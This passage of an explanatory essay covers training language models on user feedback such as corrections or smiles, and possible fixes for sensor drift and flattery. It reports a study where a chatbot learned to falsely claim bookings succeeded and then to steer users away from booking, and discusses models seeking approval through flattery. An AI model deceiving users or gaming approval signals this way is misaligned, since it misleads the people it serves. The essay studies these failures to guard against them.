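Replies that explain what was wrong may be safer to learn from than thanks. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show a model the user's next message and calculate how this changes the probability of each word in its previous answer. Training then shifts each word's probability in the same direction. If a user asks for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" become less likely in similar emails.

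Liu and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 real conversations, selected because users had corrected or criticised the answers. One model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it also improved on the other main tests. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, it gained less and got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. They also tried to use the content of complaints, which helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

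The conversations in the first study came from older models, so the model in training could not influence the users' replies it learned from. The gains show that old replies contain useful information, but they don't show that a chatbot could keep learning from replies to its own answers without starting to seek approval.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on simulated users' replies to the models' own answers. In one test, the user's preferred style switched to its opposite after 250 interactions, for example from casual to formal, and the model soon adapted. The reward changed, but the replies kept their ordinary meaning, so the test did not cover users who start to express approval differently. The researchers also warn that the method does not distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

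### Possible repairs

**Re-estimating the decoder** addresses drift. The full version of E2G, the 2021 algorithm, already refits its decoder after every random action. But it gives old records the same weight as new ones, and the gaps between random actions grow about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a thousandfold. If a sensor slips late, the program has many outdated records and few current ones. Discarding old records and exploring at a steady rate would help, but the program would then always take random actions in some of the user's rounds. Re-estimation doesn't correct for flattery, because flattered users smile just as often in new records as in old ones.

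**Using the action as an input** lets the decoder interpret a smile after flattery differently from a smile after another kind of answer. This works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users react differently to flattery. In the example, both smile 90% of the time, so the decoder would need another signal, such as whether they ask the same question again. AI-IGL, which uses such a decoder, would also require the designer to know in advance that useful answers usually succeed and flattering ones usually fail, which the learner was supposed to infer. A chatbot's answers also rarely repeat word for word, so someone would first have to sort them into kinds.

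**Occasional explicit labels** can settle this question. If 45 randomly chosen users rate each kind of answer honestly, the expected difference between 60% and 30% is about three times its standard error. Finding the same difference within a group that makes up 2% of users would take about 2,250 ratings for each kind of answer, and the designer would have to know which group to examine. Timing also matters, because a user who wrongly believes that a booking succeeded will give it a good rating. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which could capture some of the disappointment that users feel later.

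A language model can supply labels more cheaply. Williams and colleagues used one to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot no longer learned to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding general safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task.

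**Cooperative users** could deliberately make their signals clearer, an idea that Xie and colleagues leave to future work. Someone who smiles after 95% of good outcomes and 5% of bad ones, instead of 80% and 20%, raises Δψ from 0.6 to 0.9. Under the E2G bound, the learner then needs fewer than half as many exploration rounds for the same guarantee. A user who knows that smiles train the chatbot might also stop smiling at flattery. However, a gradual change in users' signals is itself a form of drift. Users also have to notice that an answer was flattering or that a booking failed before they can signal it.
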